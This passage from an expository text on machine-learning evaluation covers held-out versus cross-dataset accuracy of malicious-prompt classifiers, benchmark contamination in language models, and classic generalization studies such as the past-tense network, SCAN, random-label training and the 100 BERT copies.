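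A classifier using Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets as its training prompts. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the missing one. The AUC over all these tests was 0.912, which means the classifier put 88 of every 1,000 pairs of positive and negative prompts in the wrong order, instead of three. The AUC also fell with three other language models, by between 0.08 and 0.165.

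After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognizing the dataset from its formatting. A separate classifier identified the right dataset up to 96.6 per cent of the time. But this shortcut can't fully explain the losses of accuracy, because the largest, 25 points, was on a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts.

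Some of the loss may come from missing training data rather than missing shortcuts, since leaving out a dataset can remove the only training examples of a particular attack. The lower figure is still the relevant one for predicting how a detector will do against prompts from a new source, but it rests on only 17 sources, whose individual results vary widely.

### Contamination of language models

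Language models learn from so much text that their training data may include the test itself. A direct way to check for this *contamination* is to search the training data for strings that match the test. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that test items shared with GPT-3's training data, and for matches of 50 characters in GPT-4's. Outsiders can rarely do this because most companies don't publish their training data, and the search misses reworded items.

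Another approach is to write a new test of the same kind, as *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did for GSM8k, a popular set of mathematics word problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, called GSM1k. Accuracy tended to fall more for models that were more likely to generate the original problems word for word, which suggests that they had been trained on those problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop in accuracy.

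Reworded copies are a harder problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common they are in the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model. The researchers searched a 1 per cent sample of the text from the first training stage and all the data from later stages. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and another language model judged whether solving the passage's problem would be enough to solve the test item.

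They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a harder set from the competition site CodeForces. The standard filters they tried, all used together, removed only 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP ones. They also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data for a late training stage. Olmo's developers have since removed those copies.

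The shares of problems with a duplicate depend heavily on the judge. In a check by hand, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, comparing each problem with 100 unrelated passages would produce at least one false match for nearly every problem. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. It is also debatable whether every duplicate is a defect. One MBPP problem requires a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of code is bound to contain this routine task, and meeting it is a normal part of learning to program.

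Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the left-out problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on similar passages that were not duplicates had almost no effect. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, but the model scored close to chance on that test, so a small improvement might not have shown up.

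Testing a model on the held-out half of a benchmark can't show how much training on the other half inflated its score. The held-out problems are new to the model, but they are so similar in form to the trained ones that practice on one half improves the score on both.

#### Questioning the model itself

Auditors who don't have the training data have to look for signs of it in a model's responses. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, ask a model to predict the next token at 16 selected points in a document that may have been in its training data. They ask twice at each point, the second time with extracts from similar documents placed before the text. The extracts usually help if the document was not in the training data, but tend to spoil correct predictions if the model has memorized it. In one patent text from a model's training data, the extracts corrected 2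 predictions and spoiled 11. In a patent text from 2025, which could not have been in the training data, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

The method separated seen from unseen collections of text with an average AUC of 0.952 on 11 open models with known training data. But the unseen collections were all newer, so part of the difference may reflect their age. The method mostly failed on commercial models. Two Claude models replied like assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at about 1 per cent of the points. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi, texts that were probably in the training data scored much like texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues explain that a very capable model already predicts most familiar text correctly, so the extracts can do little to change its predictions. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

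Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for matching wording and reported that 13.8 per cent of 513 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, were contaminated. The figure for philosophy was 66.7 per cent, but the sample covered 57 subjects with about nine questions each, so that figure probably represents six questions out of nine.

Developers with more resources can prompt models at length about individual items. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model has to repair a fault, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which one model had up to 15 turns to elicit details of each task from another. All three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced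 the original repair or exact details of the task in some cases. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved reliably, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned. A model that had seen the original repair could know the name, while a better programmer who had not seen it would fail. If all 82 tasks were impossible without having seen the repair, a model that had not seen any of the repairs could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the remaining differences between leading models could easily have reflected exposure to the answers.

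OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which no model had reproduced a complete repair. In a later audit, the company estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

#### How much contamination raises a score

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show how much it helped, but contaminating a model on purpose can. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three versions of a model with seven billion weights on six mathematics and science tests. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 per cent, and the version trained on about 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six tests averaged 53.3 per cent. The third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 per cent, but the contaminated version beat it on two of the tests.

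The contaminated and clean versions also differed in their other training examples. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem. Each of its 2,048 new programming tasks came with an arbitrary key and four possible values, and only a private list linked the key to the right value, so skill alone could not raise a model's score above 25 per cent. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the other half, then compared the two copies on every task.

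Although the training data included each answer 64 times, in two formats, accuracy rose by only 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and it was 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed the names and structure of the data in them. A paraphrased test is therefore not a safe substitute for a new one. The effect varied threefold within this one study, so it cannot be used to correct scores on another benchmark.

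### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Even a test set that is free of leakage and has never been used before measures performance only on data from its own source. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call the conditions for this narrow claim internal validity. They distinguish it from external validity, which requires a result to hold up under relevant changes to the benchmark. Recht and colleagues' tests on new images gave an encouraging result on external validity. Scores fell, but a network's accuracy on the original images predicted its accuracy on the new ones very well.

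They offered a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each network has a skill *s* and each image a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

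Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides makes the right-hand side linear in *s*. On this scale, the accuracies on any two test sets therefore lie on a straight line, and the ranking can't change.

For a rough check using the published figures, suppose the new ImageNet images are harder on average but equally varied, so that every network's accuracy falls by the same amount on the transformed scale. If that amount is set to match the best network's drop from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, the predicted accuracies are 42 per cent for AlexNet and 23 per cent for an older method that scored 35.1 per cent on the old images. The measured accuracies were 44 and 24 per cent.

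John Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that the pattern, which they called "accuracy on the line", extends well beyond rebuilt test sets. It held for satellite images and wildlife camera photographs, across many model designs and amounts of training data, but was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

The model uses a single number for each network's skill, so exceptions can be expected when networks rely on different features, because one number is then not enough. For example, in a set of coloured digits, the colour might indicate the right answer 90 per cent of the time. A network that uses only colour would score 90 per cent on held-out digits and beat a network that uses only shape and scores 85. If the colour is right only 60 per cent of the time in later data, the first network's score falls to 60 and the second's stays at 85.

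*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reversed the usual pattern, in which accuracy on two data sources rises together, using coloured digits. When some training labels were wrong and the networks trained until they fitted every label, higher accuracy on the original source went with lower accuracy on a source where colour was less informative. The usual pattern returned when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong ones. A misleading cue was therefore not enough by itself to break the pattern in this experiment. Damien Teney and colleagues had reported in 2022 that reversals also occur in real datasets.

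Fomin's malicious-prompt classifiers are another example. One version used the language model's activations at the end of the user's message, and another used those a few tokens later, just before the model's reply. On one left-out dataset, the first version was right 43 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent. On another, the first was right 71 per cent of the time and the second 29 per cent.

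## Simulations of human learning: tests on deliberately chosen new items

Psychologists who use networks to study human learning often choose test items that differ from the training examples in a particular way, whereas Recht and colleagues tried to make their new test images as similar as possible to the old ones. In 1958 Jean Berko asked young children for the past tense of made-up verbs such as "rick". A child who answers "ricked" can't be repeating a form heard before, so linguists took such answers as evidence that children learn a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland built their past-tense network to show that a system with no stated rule could behave in the same way.

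### The past-tense simulation

They took 506 verbs from a frequency count of English and divided them by how common they were.

| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most common | 2 | 8 | Training from the start |
| 410 fairly common | 334 | 76 | Training from the eleventh pass |
| 86 least common | 72 | 14 | Testing only |

The program went through the ten most common verbs ten times, then through all 420 training verbs 190 times (about 80,000 trials in total). This order imitates the growth of a child's vocabulary, which starts with a few common and mostly irregular verbs and then expands quickly. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell when the other 410 verbs were added, and recovered only gradually. Children go through a similar sequence when they say "came", then "comed", then "came" again.

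*Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014) includes in its history of the debate the objection that this result relied on a change in training that did not reflect children's experience. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that their schedule made the change more abrupt than it is for a child. The dip is therefore evidence about the schedule as well as the learning procedure.

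Before the network processed a verb, the program converted the verb's sounds into active units. It first broke the word into overlapping groups of three sounds, so "came" became *#kA*, *kAm* and *Am#*, where # marks the edge of the word. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 such groups, even without counting word edges, and a unit for each would have made the network too large. The researchers therefore described each sound by a few features, such as "vowel" or "made at the back of the mouth", and let each unit stand for a sequence of three features, such as "stop, vowel, nasal". They kept 460 of these sequences, so the network had 460 input units, 460 output units and 211,600 connections. To encourage generalization, the program also turned on most of the units for similar sequences, which the researchers called blurring.

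After training, the researchers presented the 86 unseen verbs and recorded the outputs without adjusting the weights. The network got 92 per cent of the features right for regular verbs, 84 per cent for irregular ones, and 91 per cent overall. Its output for each verb was a set of active features that seldom matched any word exactly, so a second program made possible words compete for the active features and gave each word a strength between 0 and 1. They counted any word with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response.

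This competition took about 28 hours for the test verbs, and they estimated that using it throughout training would have taken more than three years. During training they compared only a few likely answers, so they could not have seen an unexpected one. The free test did produce unexpected answers, such as "membled" for "mail", which had a strength of 0.23, compared with 0.38 for "mailed".

The score for the 72 regular test verbs depends a good deal on the measure. The third row of this table comes from comparing the strengths the researchers published.

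| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Output features that were right | 92% |
| Correct form reached the threshold | 60 of 72 (83%) |
| Correct form was the strongest response | 55 of 72 (76%) |
| Correct form was the only response | 48 of 72 (67%) |

The difference is even larger for the 14 irregular verbs. Although 84 per cent of the features were right, the correct form reached the threshold for only three verbs ("bid", "wept" and "clung") and was the strongest response only for "bid". Most of a past tense repeats the stem, so an output can have most of its features right and still be the wrong word. The network produced regular forms such as "catched" for 11 of the 14 verbs, and no training example had shown that "catch" is irregular. Whether such forms should count as wrong is debatable, since a child who had never heard "caught" might well say "catched" too.

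### What the input coding supplied

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, reviewed the network's results on the same 72 regular verbs and judged them much less favourably. They counted 24 verbs, a third of the sample, for which the network did not produce the correct form alone. They judged the results for 20 of these seriously wrong. For six of the 20, including "jump" and "soak", no response reached the threshold, and for the other 14 the network produced forms unlike ordinary human mistakes, such as "toureder" for "tour".

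Rumelhart and McClelland defended their network by comparing it with Berko's children, who gave the regular form for only 51 per cent of her made-up verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that children become adults who can always produce the past tense of "soak". The two sides agreed about what the network had produced but disagreed about whether to compare it with a six-year-old or an adult.

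Their objection to the coding applies to any test of generalization. Morris Halle had pointed out that English speakers would know how to pronounce the past tense of a verb "to Bach". It would end in a *t* sound, as "walked" does, although no English word contains the final sound of the composer's name. A network with one unit for each whole sound would have no basis for this answer, because it would have no trained connections from that sound. If the units stand for features of sounds instead, the new sound activates the "voiceless" units that "walk" also activates. The designers' choice of units had therefore already determined which new words would count as similar to the trained ones.

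Blurring also helped in this way. It could change the feature at either end of a three-part sequence but never the one in the middle, so each extra unit still described a pair of neighbouring sounds. Pinker and Prince observe that English sound patterns mostly involve neighbours, and that the theory behind the network did not require blurring in this form.

The coding also made some tasks impossible. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), which contain the same groups of three sounds, so the network would have to treat them as one word. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have different past tenses, so a network that receives only the sound must get at least one of them wrong.

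Other tasks were too easy for the network. Reversing a word, so that "brag" becomes "garb", takes no more learning than copying it, because the network just connects each input unit *ABC* to the output unit *CBA* instead of to *ABC*. No human language forms words by reversal. A test on English verbs can't reveal this difference between networks and people, however many verbs it includes, because none of them requires a reversal.

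To measure what the coding contributed, researchers would have to train the same network with a different code and compare the results on the same unseen verbs. An untrained copy would not be enough of a control, because all its weights would be 0, so with thresholds at 0 each output unit would come on half the time regardless of the coding.

### People and the network on odd-sounding verbs

Many of the 72 regular test verbs resemble verbs in the training set, so applying a rule and copying similar examples would give the same answer. Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, made up verbs for which the two should give different answers. Some rhymed with many regular verbs, while others combined sounds in ways that no English verb does. Twenty-four English speakers read a definition of each made-up verb and filled in a blank in a sentence.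 The researchers also trained a new copy of the 1985 network on 422 verbs and tested it on the same made-up verbs.

The table shows how many verbs out of ten received a regular past tense. The human scores are averages over speakers. The last column gives the scores for a network trained only to repeat the stem.

| Made-up verbs | People | Network, all verbs | Network, regular verbs only | Network, repeating the stem |
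|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like "plip", with many regular rhymes | 9.5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Like "smaig", with unusual sound combinations | 9.2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Like "ploamph", with an ending no English verb has | 8.9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The scoring favoured the network, because it usually produced several forms and the researchers gave it credit if any of them was regular, even with the wrong pronunciation of "-ed". Its other answers included "freezled" for "frilg" and "leefloag" for "smeej". With ten verbs in each row, the difference between 4 and 6 means little, but the one between 8.9 and 1 is far too large for the choice of verbs to explain.

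The last two columns help to explain the failure, which lay in adding an ending to an unfamiliar stem. The network could repeat "ploamph" correctly, so the odd stem was not the problem. Leaving out the irregular verbs hardly helped, so interference from them was not the main cause. Prasada and Pinker also trained a copy on the 60 past-tense forms themselves, and it reproduced 59, so the output stage could spell them. Repeating a stem only requires connecting each input feature to the same output feature, but the choice between the three pronunciations of "-ed" depends on combinations of features, and "ploamph" contains combinations that the training verbs lacked.

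They mention another cause, specific to this network. The coding marked the edge of a word with special units, and adding an ending moves the last sounds of the stem away from the edge. The coding therefore caused part of the steep decline in the table. The network was also trained on about 420 verbs, while an adult knows thousands. Prasada and Pinker doubted that training on more English verbs would help with "ploamph", since no English verb resembles it.

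By then other researchers had built past-tense networks with hidden layers. Egedi and Sproat's network gave correct forms for 62 per cent of new regular verbs and distortions such as "conflafted" for another 25 per cent. Plunkett and Marchman's network was right on 90 per cent of new items, but they had drawn both the training and test items from a small vocabulary of 1,000 invented verbs. Prasada and Pinker argue that this 90 per cent is comparable only with the "plip" row, where the older network scored 7 out of 10.

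### Replies and later networks

McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, questioned the human side of the comparison. In two other experiments, Prasada and Pinker had asked people to rate the made-up forms. People liked "ploamphed" less than "plipped", but they also liked "ploamph" less than "plip". When Prasada and Pinker adjusted for the stem ratings, the familiarity of the sound no longer seemed to affect ratings of the past tense. McClelland and Patterson replied that this adjustment "may be correcting away a real effect".

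They cite a study by Albright and Hayes that avoided the problem by using only natural-sounding stems. More than 300 English verbs in its word list end in a voiceless sound like those at the end of "rush" and "laugh", and all of them are regular. People rated regular past tenses higher when the new verb belonged to such a reliable group. This is good evidence against a rule that applies regardless of how a verb sounds. It isn't a defense of the 1985 network, because the human scores in the table are counts of what people wrote, with nothing subtracted.

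Meaning also affects how people form past tenses. In an experiment by Michael Ramscar, people tended to give "frank" as the past tense of the made-up verb "frink" when the context suggested drinking, and were more likely to give "frinked" when it suggested blinking. The 1985 network had no units for meaning, so this difference in context could not have affected its output.

McClelland and Patterson also argue that a suitable network can come close to an exceptionless rule if the pattern it learns has no exceptions, as with the English ending "-ing". They admit that nobody had yet built a complete network of the kind they had in mind. They concede that a rule-based model could fit the evidence if its rules varied in strength, grew stronger gradually and took account of sound and meaning. Such a model's answers to new words might be impossible to tell apart from a network's.

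Seidenberg and Plaut conclude that "it is not clear who 'won' the debate." They think the network's lasting contribution was partly methodological. A working simulation produces an output for every verb, so critics could find errors like "membled", whereas a theory stated only in words makes fewer specific predictions for critics to check.

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the task in 2018 with a network that reads a verb and produces its past tense one sound at a time, so it doesn't need groups of three sounds. It got nearly all the held-out regular verbs right. In *Are we there yet?* (2019), Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater tested this kind of network on Albright and Hayes's made-up verbs. Copies that differed only in their random starting weights varied in how closely they matched people's answers. Even when combined, the copies matched those answers less closely than an older rule-based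 model did. The very high score on real held-out verbs therefore did not show whether the network treats new words as people do.

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for GPT-J, a language model with publicly available training data. They tested whether it adds "-ity" or "-ness" to turn made-up adjectives into nouns. They then fitted two models to GPT-J's training data, one that uses rules and one that uses similar stored words, and compared their predictions with GPT-J's choices. Both models predicted equally well for kinds of adjective that nearly always take the same ending. The model based on similar words did much better for kinds that vary, a difference that a test using only the regular kinds would have missed.

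### Grades of novelty

The earlier experiment with the rule of 78 held back six patterns, and the network got all six right. Suppose the experimenter instead holds back the six patterns that contain unit 3 and trains a new network on the other twelve in the same way. Output unit 3 should be off for all twelve. Its weights start at 0, so it stays off, makes no errors and receives no corrections. When the experimenter then presents 347, output unit 3 still receives 0 and stays off. The network gets all six test patterns wrong.

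The two experiments use the same task, learning procedure and set sizes, but the score is six out of six in the first and zero out of six in the second. A random split would almost never produce the second result, because only six of the 18,564 ways to choose six of the 18 patterns remove a unit from the training set altogether.

Robert Hadley (1994), in *Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, defined three grades of novelty for networks that process sentences. A network has *weak systematicity* if it can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position it also had in training. For example, it might process "John loves Mary" after training on "John sees Bill" and "Bill loves Mary". *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences that contain embedded sentences, provided that training included simple sentences with the same words in the same roles. *Strong systematicity*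 requires the network to handle known words in positions where they never appeared in training, such as "Mary" as an object when the training sentences used it only as a subject.

Hadley argued that people have strong systematicity, and he found no convincing demonstration of it in the networks he reviewed. The researchers who built them had reported good results on new sentences, but had not usually checked which words had appeared in which positions in training. In a large random sample of simple sentences, nearly every common word appears in every position it can occupy, so a randomly chosen test set contains hardly any items that require more than weak systematicity. Hadley and Hayward later built a network that they reported to be strongly systematic, so he did not think strong systematicity was impossible for networks in general.

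#### Even and odd numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Gary Marcus trained networks on a simple task, copying binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, typically giving 1110 for 1111. People who see that 1010 goes with 1010 and 0110 with 0110 will usually say that 1111 goes with 1111.

The reason is the same as for unit 3. The last output unit should be 0 in every training example, so training never pushes it to come on. The last input unit is never active, so the program never adjusts the weights from it. The other three output units learn to copy their inputs, but each output unit has its own weights, and correcting one set doesn't change the others. Marcus concluded that networks of this kind learn a separate relation for each unit, while people learn a relation between variables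 that holds for any value. Hidden layers did not solve the problem in his experiments.

One reply is that the network made no mistake about its training data. "Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" agree on every even number, so the examples don't determine the answer for odd ones. People have copied many other things before, which presumably leads them to prefer the simpler description. Marcus's networks began with random weights and no such experience. This explains the difference, but it also means that the networks, as he trained them, are poor models of what people do.

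Jeffrey Elman gave a more constructive answer by showing that a network trained on sentences could accept a noun as an object even though that noun had never been one in training. It could do so because the noun had appeared in other contexts where similar nouns also appeared. Marcus's last digit had no comparable overlap with anything.

A change in the network's design can also solve the problem. The network can use a single shared weight to connect every input digit to the output digit in the same position. If the weight starts at 0 and an output unit comes on when it receives more than 0, the first error raises the weight to 1, and the network then copies every number, odd or even. Image-recognition networks share weights across positions similarly. Marcus regarded such designs as support for his view, because the designer has built in the assumption that all digits follow the same relation.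 Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the successful network. Both sides accept that a network with entirely separate weights for each digit fails.

Alhama and Zuidema (2018), in *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, gave a network a built-in way to keep earlier items available for comparison and pre-trained it on material in which new items kept appearing. With both, the network learned to recognize repetition in items it had not been trained on.

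### Compositional splits

The past-tense debate concerned single words, and Marcus's task had only one operation. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a larger test called SCAN. It pairs about 21,000 commands in simplified English with sequences of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on different parts of this collection.

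| What the test commands required | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| New commands from a random split | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it only alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it only alone | 1.2% |

A person who learns what "jump" means and already understands "walk twice" can work out "jump twice". The networks nearly always failed at this. They succeeded with "turn left", but that did not require the same ability, because training included commands such as "walk left", whose action sequences also contain a left turn. The networks had thus practised producing that action in many combinations, whereas they had produced JUMP only by itself. Two tests that look alike to the experimenter can therefore differ greatly in how much the training data help.

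Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned this idea into a method for splitting data. A program keeps the frequencies of individual words and rules nearly equal in the training and test sets, while making the frequencies of their combinations as different as possible. When translating questions into database queries, standard network designs scored above 95 per cent with a random split but below 20 per cent on average with the new one. Because the words and rules were nearly as common in one set as in the other, missing vocabulary can't explain the drop.

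Low scores like these can be improved. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a transformer's accuracy from 35 to 81 per cent on COGS, another test of new sentence structures, mainly by changing ordinary settings such as how the network represents position and how long it trains. They noted that their versions usually scored about the same on data from the same source as the training set. A developer choosing between them with a normal validation set would therefore have had little reason to prefer the one that handled new structures better.

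In *Least-to-Most Prompting*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples that broke commands into smaller parts. Its accuracy was at least 99 per cent on every SCAN split, including the one for length. SCAN had been public for years, however. The model had also learned from a vast amount of text and code, so "jump" was not a new word to it. The result shows that a network can carry out the task, but it is not a repeat of the original test.

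#### Training a network to combine new words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, avoided familiar words by inventing a small language for each problem. In one, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. They gave 25 people 14 worked examples and asked them to interpret ten new instructions. The participants were right about 81 per cent of the time, and many of their errors followed simple habits, such as translating the words one by one from left to right.

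The researchers then trained a transformer on a long series of such problems, each with its own words and rules. During the test, it had to learn each new language in context. It got about 82 per cent right and made errors similar to people's. The researchers had deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training, so the similar errors are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they might seem.

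A network trained with the same method made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of SCAN commands that put a known word into new combinations, including those with "jump", but it got every item wrong on the split with longer action sequences. The researchers had trained it to combine new words, and each test language was new only as a further example of a familiar kind of problem. They had not trained it to produce longer answers than before.

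*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) suggests that special training is not always necessary. Standard networks learned to handle new combinations when the researchers increased the amount of data and the network size, but only if the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. This fits the "turn left" experiment, in which the test commands were new but the network had seen the relevant action in many settings.

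### Beyond the training range

The failures with longer sequences concern size, not new combinations. Tests of size are easy to build by training on small cases and testing on larger ones, but a low score may have causes other than what the model has learned. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Alex Lawsen pointed out that such answers can be longer than a model is able to write, and that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution.

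Mathematics offers cleaner cases because researchers can generate problems of any size and calculate the right answers. In *Machine Learning Detects Terminal Singularities*, Coates, Kasprzyk and Veneziale (2023) studied a family of eight-dimensional geometric shapes, each described by a small table of whole numbers. They trained a network to predict from the table whether a shape's sharp points, if any, were all of a mild type called terminal. Shapes with only this type are among the building blocks of more complicated ones, and the existing method of checking for them was slow.

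The network was right about 95 per cent of the time on held-out shapes with numbers in the same range as those in training. It did poorly on shapes with larger numbers, even though the same definition of a terminal singularity applies to them. Testing it on more held-out shapes from the original range would have made the 95 per cent estimate more precise, but would not have revealed this problem.

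The high score within the range was still useful to the mathematicians because it suggested that the table contained a simpler sign of terminal singularities than anyone had noticed. They then found an exact criterion and proved it. The proof covers every shape that meets its conditions, however large the numbers are.

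## Controlled training experiments: equal scores, different behaviour

A proof can cover numbers of any size, but nobody has one for a network that compares sentences or plays a video game. Researchers can instead train one design several times, changing a single thing between runs, such as the labels or the random starting weights, and compare the results.

### Untrained networks and random labels

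The most basic comparison is with the same network before training. When all its weights are 0, the network for the rule of 78 turns on no output units and gets none of the six held-out patterns right, so its later score of six comes entirely from training. The comparison is more informative when researchers train only part of a network, or train a small classifier on its activations. Rosenblatt's perceptron could learn even though the wiring between its retina and its association units was random and never changed. If a classifier does equally well on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, its score is no evidence that training the network helped.

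Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used a different control. They kept the CIFAR-10 training images, replaced every label with a random one, and trained the same networks with the same settings. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy.

| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Held-out accuracy, true labels | Held-out accuracy, random labels |
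|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Inception | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 99.8% | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 100% | 100% | 52.4% | 10.5% |

Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, a network learned 95 per cent of more than a million random labels. As with the lookup table for the rule of 78, only the held-out score distinguishes such a network from one trained on the true labels.

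Memorizing also takes few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* adjustable values can produce any chosen outputs for *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. The first *d* weights turn each image into a single number *z*, different for every image. Hidden unit *j* then outputs *z* minus its threshold, or 0 if that is negative. Suppose three images have *z* = 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, and the arbitrary labels are 5, 0 and 7. The first image activates only the first hidden unit, so an output weight of 5 gives the right label. The second image also activates the second unit, which needs a weight of −10 because 2 × 5 − 10 = 0. The third image activates all three units, and the third unit needs a weight of 12 because 3 × 5 − 2 × 10 + 12 = 7. Each new weight corrects the output for one image without changing the outputs for earlier ones.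 For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this takes about 103,000 values, and the networks in the table have well over a million.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the experiment that deep networks are not limited to fitting fairly simple functions, yet still generalize well on natural data. This conflicts with an older explanation of good held-out scores, which held that a given type of network could fit only fairly simple functions, so one that fitted thousands of examples had probably found a real pattern. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain much either. When Zhang and colleagues switched them off, the Inception network's held-out accuracy fell only from 89.1 to 85.8 per cent. The reason deep networks generalize well must lie partly in the data and in which of the many possible fits training reaches.

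A network trained on random labels still differs from an untrained one. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the main directions of variation in such a network's weights line up with those in the images. Because of this, training on random labels can help a network later learn real labels for new images, although in some settings it does harm. A held-out score at chance did not show this difference, much as it did not show what Hetherington and Seidenberg's network retained of the sums it had forgotten.

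### One hundred copies of BERT

Random labels remove the task from the training data. A milder experiment keeps the same data and design and changes only the *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They started with 100 identical copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and *fine-tuned* each one, or trained it further, on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

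Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on 9,815 held-out pairs. Two copies gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the pairs on average, and all 100 were right on the same 6,526 pairs. The researchers then used a diagnostic test called HANS, which includes pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. A network that relies on shared words will get these pairs wrong. Each pair has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

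| Pair (the second sentence does not follow) | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctor." | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The MNLI scores span a range narrower than the error bar on a single score, so choosing the copy with the best score would have been close to choosing at random. The copies depended on the shortcut to different extents, and *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that they also fall into two groups internally. In the last row, by contrast, every copy failed on the passive sentences, so training more copies would have given no warning of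 that fault.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and that the seed determines which set training reaches. They recommend using more varied training examples or networks with stronger inductive biases.

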